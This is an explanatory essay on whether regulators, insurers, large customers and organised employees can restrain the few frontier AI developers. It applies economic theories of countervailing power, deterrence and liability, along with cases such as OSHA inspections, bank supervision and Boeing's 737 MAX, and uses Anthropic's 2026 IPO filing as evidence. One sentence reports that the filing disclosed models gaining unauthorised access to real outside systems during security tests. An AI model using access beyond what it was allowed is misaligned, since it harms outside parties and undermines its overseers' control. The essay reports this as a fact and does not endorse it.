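# Do regulators, insurers, large customers and employees deter unsafe conduct by the few frontier AI developers?

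## Who are the outside parties, and why might they restrain a dominant AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. There are few of them, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, compete with them, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba follow. Their models write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. People can use the same abilities to break into computer systems or to help design a biological weapon, and a model may also act in ways its makers did not intend. Much of the damage would fall on people who never bought anything from the company.

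Each frontier AI developer depends on counterparties, meaning outside or organised parties whose permission, money, insurance cover or labour it needs. The four with the most obvious leverage are regulators, insurers, large customers and employees who act together. If they used that leverage to demand more care, a developer would have a reason to listen.

Unsafe conduct means training, testing or releasing a model with less care than the possible harm to others warrants. American judges have a rule of thumb for how much care that is, from Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case. It says a precaution should be taken when its burden is smaller than the probability of the accident times the loss. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $10 million and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 billion disaster. The expected saving is $50 million, so skipping the month is unsafe even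 if nothing goes wrong. Nobody has a firm number for the probability of an accident with frontier models, which is one reason people who accept the rule still disagree about particular releases.

### Galbraith's theory and Stigler's objection

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that power on one side of a market gives rise to power on the other, which he called countervailing power. He concluded that competition among sellers, which the textbooks of his day relied on to stop firms from charging too much, had largely gone from industries such as steel and cars, where a handful of companies made most of the output. He thought another check had developed among the people who must deal with such firms. They have a strong motive to organise, and once organised they can claim a share of the firms' large profits.

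Galbraith's first example was unions. He observed that strong American unions mostly faced strong corporations, while farm workers, who sold their labour to many small employers, had hardly any unions. His other example was large retailers. Chain stores bought in such volume that they could bargain manufacturers down, and so acted for shoppers who could never have bargained alone. Consumer co-operatives did the same in Scandinavia. Galbraith did not think this happened everywhere. The weaker side needs some minimum of opportunity and capacity to organise, and he wanted government to step in where that was missing. He also expected the check to fail when demand is very strong, since a seller with more orders than it can fill has little need to please a big buyer.

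George Stigler, another American economist, replied in *The Economist Plays with Blocs* (1954) by asking why a bargain between two powerful parties should eliminate a monopoly profit when they could divide it. If a steelmaker earns $100 million more than it would under competition, and a new union wins $40 million of this in wages, the workers are better off. But the price of steel hasn't changed, and its buyers still pay the whole $100 million. The same doubt applies to Galbraith's retailers, because a chain store passes the discounts it extracts on to shoppers only if it has rivals of its own.

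Stigler was writing about prices, but his objection is stronger when applied to safety. A buyer of overpriced steel can see the price, while someone who lives near a future accident does not know that a negotiation is going on, and a strong insurer or customer will bargain for itself. The two sides may even join forces at the outsider's expense, which the economists Walter Adams and James Brock called coalescing power. It therefore matters whose interests each counterparty represents, as well as how strong it is.

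### The four counterparties

| Counterparty | What the developer needs from it | What it can withhold | Whose interests it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Permission to operate, sell or raise capital | Approvals; it can also fine and give orders | The public, by law |
| Insurers | Cover for large losses | Cover, or cover at a bearable price | Their own owners and policyholders |
| Large customers | Revenue | Orders and renewals | Their own businesses |
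| Employees acting together | Scarce skills and knowledge | Their work | Themselves, and any cause that brought them to the firm |

Only the regulator has a duty to people outside the deal. Insurers, large customers and employees protect those people when doing so happens to serve their own interests or, in the employees' case, match their convictions.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed a Form S-1, the registration statement in which a company sets out its finances and risks before selling shares to the American public. The filing made it easier to see how much a developer needs each of these parties. It is also a small example of a regulator's power, since Anthropic could not sell shares until the statement took effect with the Securities and Exchange Commission. That power protects investors, but it gives the Commission no say over whether a Claude model is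 fit for release.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's top five customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, about 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous twelve months, and 11,900 had each brought in at least $100,000. Losing one large account would hurt Anthropic but would not threaten the company.

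Anthropic has 5,300 employees, a small workforce for a business of its size, and has warned investors that staff who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt it was not living up to that mission. Insurers are an unusual case because the developer may need insurance that nobody sells. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the losses from a catastrophic incident.

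Suppliers and shareholders also have leverage, but the table omits them because their returns depend mostly on growth. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes circular deals in which Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on computing from Amazon and about $114.5 billion on computing from Google. Either supplier could cut off a careless developer's computing, but it would lose sales and reduce the value of its own stake. Anthropic's new shareholders have little control in any case, since its seven co-founders together direct a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on key corporate matters.

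### The developers and their revenue

Anthropic went public in November 2026, the first major frontier developer to do so, and its figures are now the most reliable in the industry. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* puts its run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, at $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month. That number comes from the company's own filing, but a run rate is a management measure outside the audited accounts. American securities rules require audits of annual accounts but not of interim ones.

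The evidence is thinner for OpenAI, which remains private. Its latest reported annualised revenue is $50 billion, as of the end of November. That figure comes from unnamed people cited in a December Wall Street Journal report, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. But it is consistent with an earlier on-the-record statement by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that the company ended the third quarter close to that rate. The figure for actual revenue that quarter, $10 billion, also comes from an unnamed person, cited by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

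Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian report on the quarter. This difference raises Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, though probably not enough to change which company ranks higher. If cloud partners handle half of Anthropic's sales and kept as much as half of that money (a share assumed only for this test), its run rate on OpenAI's basis would still be about $61 billion. Comparable figures for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are hard to extract because they build their models inside larger businesses.

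The lead in sales changed once in under a year. Bloomberg's reported growth rates imply that OpenAI took in about $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, roughly what Anthropic made in the whole second half of that year. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.56 billion and OpenAI somewhat under $7 billion. Buyers' opinions of the models have changed faster. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analyst's close reading of the document, describes a rough third quarter for Anthropic, when users disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's sales surged after GPT-6 launched in September. Then GPT-6.2 disappointed, and OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed flat for two months, while Anthropic's rose by $10 billion in the first of those months.

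### Does the market tend towards one firm?

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that frontier AI developers now compete fiercely, but that their costs push the market towards concentration. A developer must spend heavily on training a model before its first sale, while serving each additional user is comparatively cheap. If training costs F and serving each unit costs c, one firm can supply q units for F + cq, while two firms splitting the same customers spend 2F + cq. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can always supply it more cheaply than several could. Korinek and Vipra add that the market could tip towards an early leader, and that firms which own the chips and data centres can favour their own models.

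Anthropic's filing lends this some support. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that the company had committed about $895 billion by the end of September, nearly all of it for computing. Anthropic competes for that computing with richer firms that build models themselves. Few newcomers could sign such contracts. Mowshowitz also infers from the filing that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If the plan works, a small lead could keep growing.

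A 2026 essay in the *Minnesota Law Review* denies that frontier AI is a natural monopoly, and so far the year's events fit this view better. A natural monopolist should pull away from its rivals, but in the third quarter Anthropic and OpenAI grew at almost the same rate, 47 percent and nearly 50 percent, while OpenAI cut prices aggressively. The cost formula helps to explain why. F buys a lead that lasts only until someone trains a better model, so every firm must keep paying it. The other cost, c, is probably not small either. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against $16.3 billion of revenue, and it says that its agents need more computing than its other products. The $9 billion covers both training and serving, so it doesn't establish the size of c, but it casts doubt on the idea that the product costs almost nothing to supply.

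The market looks like a tight oligopoly with an unstable ranking and no dominant firm. Galbraith's theory covers this case, since the steel and car makers he described were also oligopolies. Competition can both help and harm safety. A customer who finds one developer careless can switch to another, which gives it leverage that a monopolist's customer would lack. But a developer with a rival only one model behind has a strong reason to avoid delay, and as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

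### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

When a coding agent deletes a client's database, the client knows who did it and can cancel the contract. The victim of a cyberattack planned with a model's help has no contract with the developer to cancel. Economists call such third-party harm, which falls on people outside the dealings that caused it, a negative externality.

Studies of other industries suggest that a firm suffers more when it harms its customers or investors than when it harms third parties. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, 2017) examined how share prices moved when British authorities announced penalties against financial firms. The losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they occurred only where a firm had wronged its customers or investors. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005)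 found that American companies that broke environmental law lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so there was little sign that customers or business partners punished them further. Nobody has run this test on AI developers, and a company whose sales depend on trust in its models might lose more than a polluter does.

Anthropic's IPO filing shows that third-party harm from AI is no longer only hypothetical. The company told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported. It also disclosed a less serious problem that had already occurred, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The filing also shows that a developer can earn money from misuse. Anthropic estimated that between 5 and 7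 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later caught breaking its usage policies. On nine months' revenue of about $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Not every violation harms someone, but when one does, the developer has been paid by the customer responsible for harm that falls on an outsider.

The same gap appears in the example of the extra month of testing. If customers would suffer only a tenth of the $50 billion disaster, a developer that answers to them alone expects the extra month to save $5 million. The month costs $10 million, so the developer skips it and releases the model. Another counterparty has to make the developer count the other nine tenths of the harm. Whether it can do so depends on conditions such as how likely it is to notice the carelessness and how much it can make the developer lose.

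## When does pressure from outside change what a developer does?

The economist Gary Becker assumed in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) that people break a rule when they expect to gain more by doing so than by spending their time and money on something else. Suppose a firm gains G by taking less care, with a probability p of being caught and losing L. On Becker's assumption, a firm that cares only about its average result holds back if p × L is larger than G. The loss could be a fine, a cancelled contract, a refused licence or the departure of a research team.

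Suppose the extra month of testing costs a developer $10 million, and a regulator that requires it has a one-in-five chance of discovering that the developer skipped it. If the fine is $30 million, skipping the month costs the developer $6 million on average, so it skips. Raising the fine to $60 million brings that average to $12 million, and the developer runs the tests. The regulator could also reach $12 million by keeping the fine at $30 million and doubling its chance of discovery.

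Becker pointed out that police and courts are expensive, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders care only about the average penalty they can expect, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. But he showed that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionally higher penalty. He cited studies of seven serious crimes, including robbery and car theft, in which the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the severity of the punishment. Those studies covered individuals, so they are weak evidence about an AI developer, but they suggest that a counterparty able to see what a developer is doing may deter unsafe conduct better than one that can only threaten a huge penalty.

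### Penalties larger than the firm can pay

Enormous fines cannot make up for rare inspections when the fine needed to deter a firm exceeds its wealth. The American law professor John Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, called this the deterrence trap. He imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of conviction is 8 percent, only a penalty above $12.5 million would deter it, which is more than it can pay. A court also cannot imprison the company, as it could a person who was unable to pay.

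Coffee expected the trap to be common because companies can hide most offences. Price-fixing takes several firms and so leaves many witnesses, but a safety violation can be known only within one firm, and the people it injures may never learn the cause. Those responsible may also think of it as a judgment call and so hardly fear punishment. Skipping a safety test on an AI model fits this description well.

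The deterrent effect of accident liability is also limited by what the defendant can pay. Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that a person with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were only $30,000, since nobody can collect the rest. Economists call such a person judgment-proof. Shavell also gave the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets and plans for a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely. An AI developer could likewise train a model that is too dangerous to train, or test it too little afterwards.

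Without the regulator in the testing example, the developer faces only the courts. If it had to pay in full for a $50 billion disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, it would run the tests. But a developer with $5 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 million and it skips the tests. It would need more than $10 billion in assets before liability made the tests worth their cost, or more than $20 billion if victims had only an even chance of winning in court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate these two problems: some defendants never reach court, and others cannot pay. Courts could make up for the missing defendants by awarding more against those who do appear, but a larger award has no effect on a firm that has already run out of money.

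Shavell found that the legal rule also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, so taking care only lowers the chance that it will have to pay. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so proper care removes its liability entirely. Suppose that a two-in-a-thousand chance of disaster remains even after the extra month, and that judges accept the month as proper care. The developer with $5 billion then expects to pay nothing if it tests and $15 million (three in a thousand of $5 billion) if it doesn't, so it spends the $10 million on testing. Negligence law could therefore restrain a developer that strict liability would not, provided that judges can determine what proper care is. That will be difficult because experts disagree about particular releases.

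The leading developers are richer than this example assumes. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so it could probably pay a $50 billion judgment. But it has warned investors about accidents too large for insurers to cover. Such an accident would destroy much of its share value, making it harder to raise money for the victims. Limited liability, which Coffee (2022) calls a ceiling, would prevent victims from recovering the rest from shareholders. A much smaller judgment would exhaust a smaller developer's funds.

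Some remedies do not depend on the firm's own assets. Shavell considered threatening individuals with prison and extending liability to a parent company or another party that controls the firm. Governments could also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. This would discourage poorly funded firms from entering a dangerous business too readily (Shavell 2005), but it would also exclude firms that could pay for the harm they cause on average, though not for the worst case. Compulsory insurance is another option, but it makes firms more careful only if insurers can observe how careful they are.

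Direct safety regulation has the advantage of taking effect before an accident. A regulator can block a release even if the developer doesn't have $50 billion to pay for the harm it might cause. But the regulator must know which precautions to demand, and a firm that complies pays nothing towards any harm that still occurs.

### Penalties that miss the people who decide

Becker's condition treats a developer as one person weighing gains against penalties. Coffee objected that managers make the decisions, and their interests differ from the company's. Suppose an offence carries a 40 percent risk of conviction for the company, while a manager who obeys the law has a 50 percent chance of being fired for missing a profit target. The company would prefer that he obey, but he may break the law anyway because its conviction would hurt him only indirectly. Coffee thought that most corporate crime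 began this way, with middle managers whose head office demanded results and took little interest in methods. A decision to release a frontier model probably reaches the top of the company, so his account fits daily testing and reporting better than it fits the launch.

Senior managers are not necessarily more cautious. Coffee described experiments in which business people took more risk when deciding in small groups than when deciding alone. He suspected that groups become too optimistic about overcoming difficulties, which would lower their estimate of the chance of punishment, whatever the true chance. *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* also concludes that companies respond less to threats of legal punishment than the classic model predicts.

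Shareholders could put pressure on managers, but only if penalties hurt shareholders. Coffee (2021) complained that cash fines now seem mainly to raise share prices, presumably because investors had feared something worse. He favoured an "equity fine", which a company pays in newly issued shares, reducing existing shareholders' stakes. A company short of cash could still pay an equity fine, but the fine would be worth little if the share price collapsed.

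### Why a strong counterparty may still leave outsiders unprotected

Stigler's objection, that two strong parties may share the profits, holds even when the counterparty has a veto. Suppose a developer wants to deliver a model to a large customer before finishing its tests. Early delivery is worth 16 to the developer and costs the customer 6 in extra work on its own systems. Together they gain 10, but early delivery also exposes outsiders to expected harm of 30.

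If the customer is weak, the developer delivers early and the customer loses 6. If the customer can refuse, it will want at least 6 to agree, and the developer will pay up to 16. A discount of 11 leaves each of them 5 better off than if the customer refused. The customer's power gets it a discount, but the model still goes out early and outsiders still lose 30.

Whatever the numbers, two parties who can pay each other freely will choose the option that gives them the largest combined total, because any other option would leave them less to share. Bargaining power only decides how they split the total. The economist Ronald Coase made this result famous in 1960, but he was writing about cases in which everyone affected could join the bargain. Here the outsiders would pay up to 30 to stop the delivery if they knew they were at risk and could organise in time.

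Liability can change the total. If victims could collect the full 30 from the developer, the pair would lose 20 instead of gaining 10, and they would wait for the tests. If the developer could pay only 8, the pair would still gain 2 and would not wait.

A private bargain can protect outsiders if the other party to it would bear more of the harm than the developer and that party would gain together. Suppose early delivery is worth 10 to a developer and its customer but causes 30 in harm. If 12 of that harm fell on the customer, the pair would lose 2 by delivering early. Employees' concern for outsiders can have the same effect. If a bargain were worth 10 to a developer and its staff, employees who minded outsiders' losses half as much as their own would count 30 in harm as a loss of 15, which is more than the developer could pay them out of the gain.

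Sometimes a developer cannot pay an outside party to drop its objection. A customer might accept a release in return for a discount, but an honest regulator can still stop it, because taking a share of the profits in return for approval would be accepting a bribe. The developer can still try to buy approval less openly, by promising a later job or political support.

A deal can also fail because the two sides have different information. If the customer wrongly believes that early delivery is worth 30 to the developer, it may hold out for a discount of 20. The developer then refuses and tests the model before delivering it. Outsiders cannot rely on such mistakes, because a similar one could prevent an agreement to do more testing.

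### Threats that hurt the one who makes them

Werle, in *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail* (2019), imagined a bank that can make $500 million from an illegal business with a 10 percent chance of prosecution. A $5 billion fine would cancel the expected gain. But the managers know that regulators fear a financial crisis if the fine reaches $2 billion, so they expect nothing higher. The expected penalty is then $200 million, which leaves the bank with an expected gain of $300 million. The bank is an indispensable firm, meaning that its counterparties cannot stop dealing with it without serious loss to themselves. Its punishment is limited to what the government dares to impose, which may be less than the bank could pay.

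HSBC paid $1.92 billion over money laundering for Mexican drug cartels, and prosecutors charged no individuals. At a Senate hearing in March 2013, US Attorney General Eric Holder acknowledged that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the national economy.

Prosecutors had already seen the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapse after a conviction. A jury convicted it in June 2002 over its part in the Enron scandal, and the Securities and Exchange Commission barred it from auditing public companies. Thousands of people lost their jobs when it collapsed two months later. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. By then the Justice Department had told prosecutors to weigh the side effects of a conviction before charging a company. As Werle recounts, the accounting firm KPMG argued during its own tax-shelter case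 that only four big firms remained, too few to lose another. The government settled and did not suspend KPMG from auditing the Justice Department.

Being indispensable reduces a company's punishment but does not always prevent it. French ministers and central bankers warned that a heavy penalty on BNP Paribas, which had helped clients evade American sanctions, could restrict credit across France. The bank still pleaded guilty and paid $8.9 billion. But Werle notes that another bank had paid over ten times as much per dollar of illegal transactions, and that BNP's shares rose by more than 3 percent after the settlement.

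A customer whose products run on one developer's model is in a similar position to those prosecutors. If the developer's carelessness costs the customer $15 million, but leaving would cost $40 million in rewritten software and lost business, the customer will complain and stay. A developer that can work this out has no reason to take the customer's threats to leave seriously. If the customer already uses a rival's model as well, leaving might cost only $5 million, and the threat becomes believable.

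A smaller penalty may also be more credible than a large one. The customer can postpone expanding its contract without rewriting anything. Similarly, Werle wants prosecutors to charge individual managers because a bank can survive losing an executive more easily than losing its licence. He also wants settlements to require internal reforms, checked by an independent monitor.

### Few developers, and a race between them

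Having only a few developers can strengthen outside pressure. A regulator can watch three companies more closely than thirty, and each company has more to lose from an accident that discredits the whole industry. Suppose a disaster at any developer would make customers and governments stop using frontier models for a while, costing the industry $100 billion. A developer with half the market would lose $50 billion, and one with a twentieth would lose $5 billion. If skipping the extra month of testing adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster, the large developer expects to lose $50 million and runs the tests, while the small one expects to lose $5 million and skips them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) identifies this shared reputation as one of several distortions in frontier AI.

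In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) thought that concentration might help developers take safety risks into account, because competition can push them to release models sooner and spend less on safety research. But they warned that concentration also weakens market discipline, may help producers capture their regulators, and could let one fault in a widely used model spread to everything built on it. They suggested regulating the most advanced producers somewhat like public utilities. Their argument is theoretical and dates from when OpenAI was the clear leader, so it does not show which effect is larger now.

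Concentration also makes each developer harder to replace, so a regulator may see more misconduct but be more reluctant to punish it, as prosecutors were with KPMG. A few rich companies can also agree on what to lobby for more easily than many small ones.

A developer gains more from taking less care when it is in a close race with rivals. The extra month of testing costs $10 million, but suppose it also gives a rival time to win customers worth $200 million in profit. That profit is less than 4 percent of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The developer now gains $210 million by skipping the month. Full liability for the disaster, which averages $50 million, no longer deters the developer, even if it could pay in full.

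Most of that $210 million is not a saving to society, because the customers one developer loses go to another. Apart from what customers lose by waiting for the model, the month still costs society $10 million, which is still worth paying under Learned Hand's rule. If every developer has to wait the same month, nobody falls behind and the $200 million loss disappears. The $60 million fine with a one-in-five chance of discovery would then be enough again.

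A rule that binds the whole industry can therefore work with a much smaller penalty than pressure on one company needs. A customer or a group of employees can usually press only the developer it buys from or works for, so its pressure has to outweigh the full $210 million. A national regulator faces part of the same problem if a close rival operates abroad.

### Five tests for a counterparty

A developer's expected loss from a counterparty is the chance that the counterparty notices unsafe conduct, times the chance that it then acts, times the damage it can do. A customer with a 50% chance of noticing, a 20% chance of acting and an $80 million contract to cancel creates an expected loss of $8 million. That is less than the $10 million cost of the tests, so the threat alone would not justify running them, even without a race between developers. A customer that poses an expected loss above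 $10 million might still accept unsafe conduct in return for a discount, so the five questions that follow cover its motives as well as its strength.

1. Does it bear the harm, or represent the people who do? A counterparty that the accident would not touch can settle for money. One that would suffer itself, or has a duty to those who would, has a reason to refuse.

2. Can it see the conduct? It needs to know how the developer trains and tests its models, preferably before release. If it learns only from accidents, it learns too late for the victims and may never discover the careless decisions that happened to turn out well.

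3. Can it withhold something that matters? The developer must stand to lose more than it gains by cutting care, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. An account worth a thousandth of its revenue is unlikely to be enough.

4. Would it carry out the threat? This depends on what the counterparty would lose by doing so, and on whether it has prepared a substitute or a smaller penalty that it can afford to impose.

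5. Is it independent of the developer? Amazon and Google, with their stakes in Anthropic, are not. An official who hopes to work for a developer, or who relies on the developer for all technical advice, may also be reluctant to act.

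## Have regulators restrained dominant firms in other industries?

Safety regulators rely heavily on inspections, but it is hard to tell whether inspections make firms safer. Inspectors often visit because of an accident or a complaint. Injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so a fall after an inspection is weak evidence that the inspection worked.

### Random inspections

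From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but did not. Levine told a congressional committee that the inspected firms then had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied, and they found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales. They counted injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury records, which can make a firm look more dangerous than before.

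The federal agency, OSHA, ran a similar lottery among workplaces with very high injury rates. Arnold Ventures, which funded a study of 13,251 of them, reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. But OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces it had chosen, and it later inspected about a quarter of those it had not, so the comparison understates the effect of an inspection. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 percent over five years. They also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most.

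Levine's California study is good evidence that inspections work, but the firms in it were very unlike dominant ones. Each had a single site, and they averaged 34 employees. Their accidents also hurt their own workers, so the firms gained when injuries fell. Levine estimates that an inspection saved about $33,000 in workers' compensation costs over five years. Some firms may have learned from the inspector about a hazard that was worth fixing anyway. A firm whose accidents mostly hurt outsiders would have less reason to keep up the improvement after the inspector left.

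The studies may also understate the effect of inspections. A firm that expects a visit may take more care even if no inspector comes. This caution would affect both the firms chosen for inspection and those not chosen, so comparing the two groups cannot detect it.

### Naming violators in public

In 2009 OSHA adopted a national policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever an inspection led to a penalty above a cutoff, which was $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. Firms with penalties just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, except that they are more likely to appear in the news. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference to study how other employers reacted.

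Johnson looked at 9,761 inspections of workplaces in the same sector as a penalised firm and within five kilometres of it. OSHA's offices applied its press-release rule loosely, so a penalty just above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Workplaces near firms just above the cutoff still had 0.40 fewer violations than those near firms just below it, against an average of 2.3. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 implies that an actual press release reduced violations by about 1.7, or 73 percent. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much. The 73 percent estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from a fall of about a fifth to no violations at all.

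The effect also depended on unions. A press release reduced violations at other workplaces by about 1.8 where unions were strong, but made no measurable difference where they were weak. Johnson concluded that employers feared what their workers would do with the news. Places with strong unions differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove this. But if he is right, the regulator's publicity worked because workers could act on it. News of a violation at one AI developer would reach its few rivals without help from local newspapers, but it might change little if the rivals' employees and customers had no way to respond.

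### Closer supervision of banks

Banks are a closer comparison, since some are very large and their failure harms people who never dealt with them. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, divides the country into twelve districts, and supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks. A bank that ranks fourth in its district may therefore get more attention than an equally large bank that ranks tenth in another. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that a district's five largest banks received 15 to 50 percent more hours of supervision than banks of similar size outside the top five in their own districts.

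In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) matched these closely watched banks with similar banks elsewhere. They found that the closely watched banks made safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less when their industry did badly, while growing as fast and being as profitable as the others. They also found that shareholders earned lower stock returns, in proportion to the reduced risk.

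Nobody assigned the extra supervision at random, so the banks may have differed in ways that the matching missed. For example, a bank that is large for its district may lend to steadier local businesses. The method also has to match each top-five bank with a similar bank that ranks below the top five in its own district. No such match is likely to exist for JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, so the findings apply mainly to banks that the government could allow to fail.

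The largest banks are harder to restrain because they can expect a rescue. In September 2008 the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. Panic spread through the financial system, and the government then rescued the insurer AIG and, two months later, Citigroup. Lenders who expect such a rescue have little reason to charge a bank more when it takes risks. The bank can then take risks with cheaply borrowed money, keeping the profit if it succeeds and leaving part of the loss to the public if it fails. Two federal agencies closely supervised Citigroup but did not stop it from building up the mortgage investments that nearly destroyed it. Citigroup might have taken even larger risks without that supervision.

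Prosecutors have also held back from charging banks of this size, as they did with HSBC. But in 2018 the Federal Reserve penalized Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, after employees opened huge numbers of accounts that customers had never asked for. The Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its controls, and did not lift the limit until June 2025. Customers could still use their accounts and branches, so the Fed could keep the limit in place without risking a panic. The bank spent seven years satisfying its supervisors, which suggests that the limit kept up the pressure, although nobody knows how quickly it would have reformed otherwise.

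### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing is one of two companies that make most of the world's large airliners, so airlines and governments cannot easily do without it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new Boeing design before airlines can carry passengers in it, as well as the factory and each finished plane.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything itself. American law allows it to delegate checks to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. From 2009 Boeing chose and managed these employees, under FAA oversight. The arrangement gives the FAA access to people who know the aircraft well, but an engineer who delays a design on the FAA's behalf is also delaying their own employer.

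Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a race with Airbus, which had already launched a more fuel-efficient A320. The MAX included flight-control software called MCAS, which could repeatedly push the plane's nose down if one sensor gave a faulty reading. Two MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that information about the MCAS software had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with each other, which made it hard for anyone there to see how dangerous the software could be. The transport committee of the House of Representatives was harsher in 2020. It found that Boeing had withheld important facts about MCAS from the FAA, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of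 problems and not passed them on. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had seen undue pressure. The committee also criticised Boeing's determination to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, a goal it had backed with a financial promise to its customer Southwest.

Delegation explains why the FAA missed the danger before the first crash, but not how the agency responded afterwards. Its own analysts then estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the software. The FAA warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. After the second crash, China, the European Union and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The FAA had the information and legal power to act sooner, but it judged the risk acceptable for a few months.

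The Federal Aviation Administration kept the 737 MAX grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had redesigned the flight-control software to compare readings from two sensors. The agency also stopped Boeing's employees from approving individual MAX planes and gave the job to its own inspectors. In January 2021, the Justice Department agreed to postpone and eventually drop a fraud charge against Boeing in return for $2.5 billion. Most of the money was compensation for airlines and victims' families, and the criminal fine was about $244 million.

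### The limit on MAX production

These measures did not fix the problems in Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a nearly new MAX in flight. According to Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production*, investigators linked the failure to missing bolts and to inadequate training and oversight at Boeing. In response, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 planes a month.

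At first the limit had little direct effect on output. Fortune (2025) reported that production in 2024 fell well below 38 a month as Boeing dealt with investigations and an almost eight-week machinists' strike. The limit began to matter when Boeing was ready to increase production. In October 2025 the FAA allowed 42 planes a month, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. In May 2026 it supported a rise to 47, and told AviationPros that its inspectors had again reviewed production extensively. Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) reported that chief executive Kelly Ortberg said the company should reach that rate within a couple of months.

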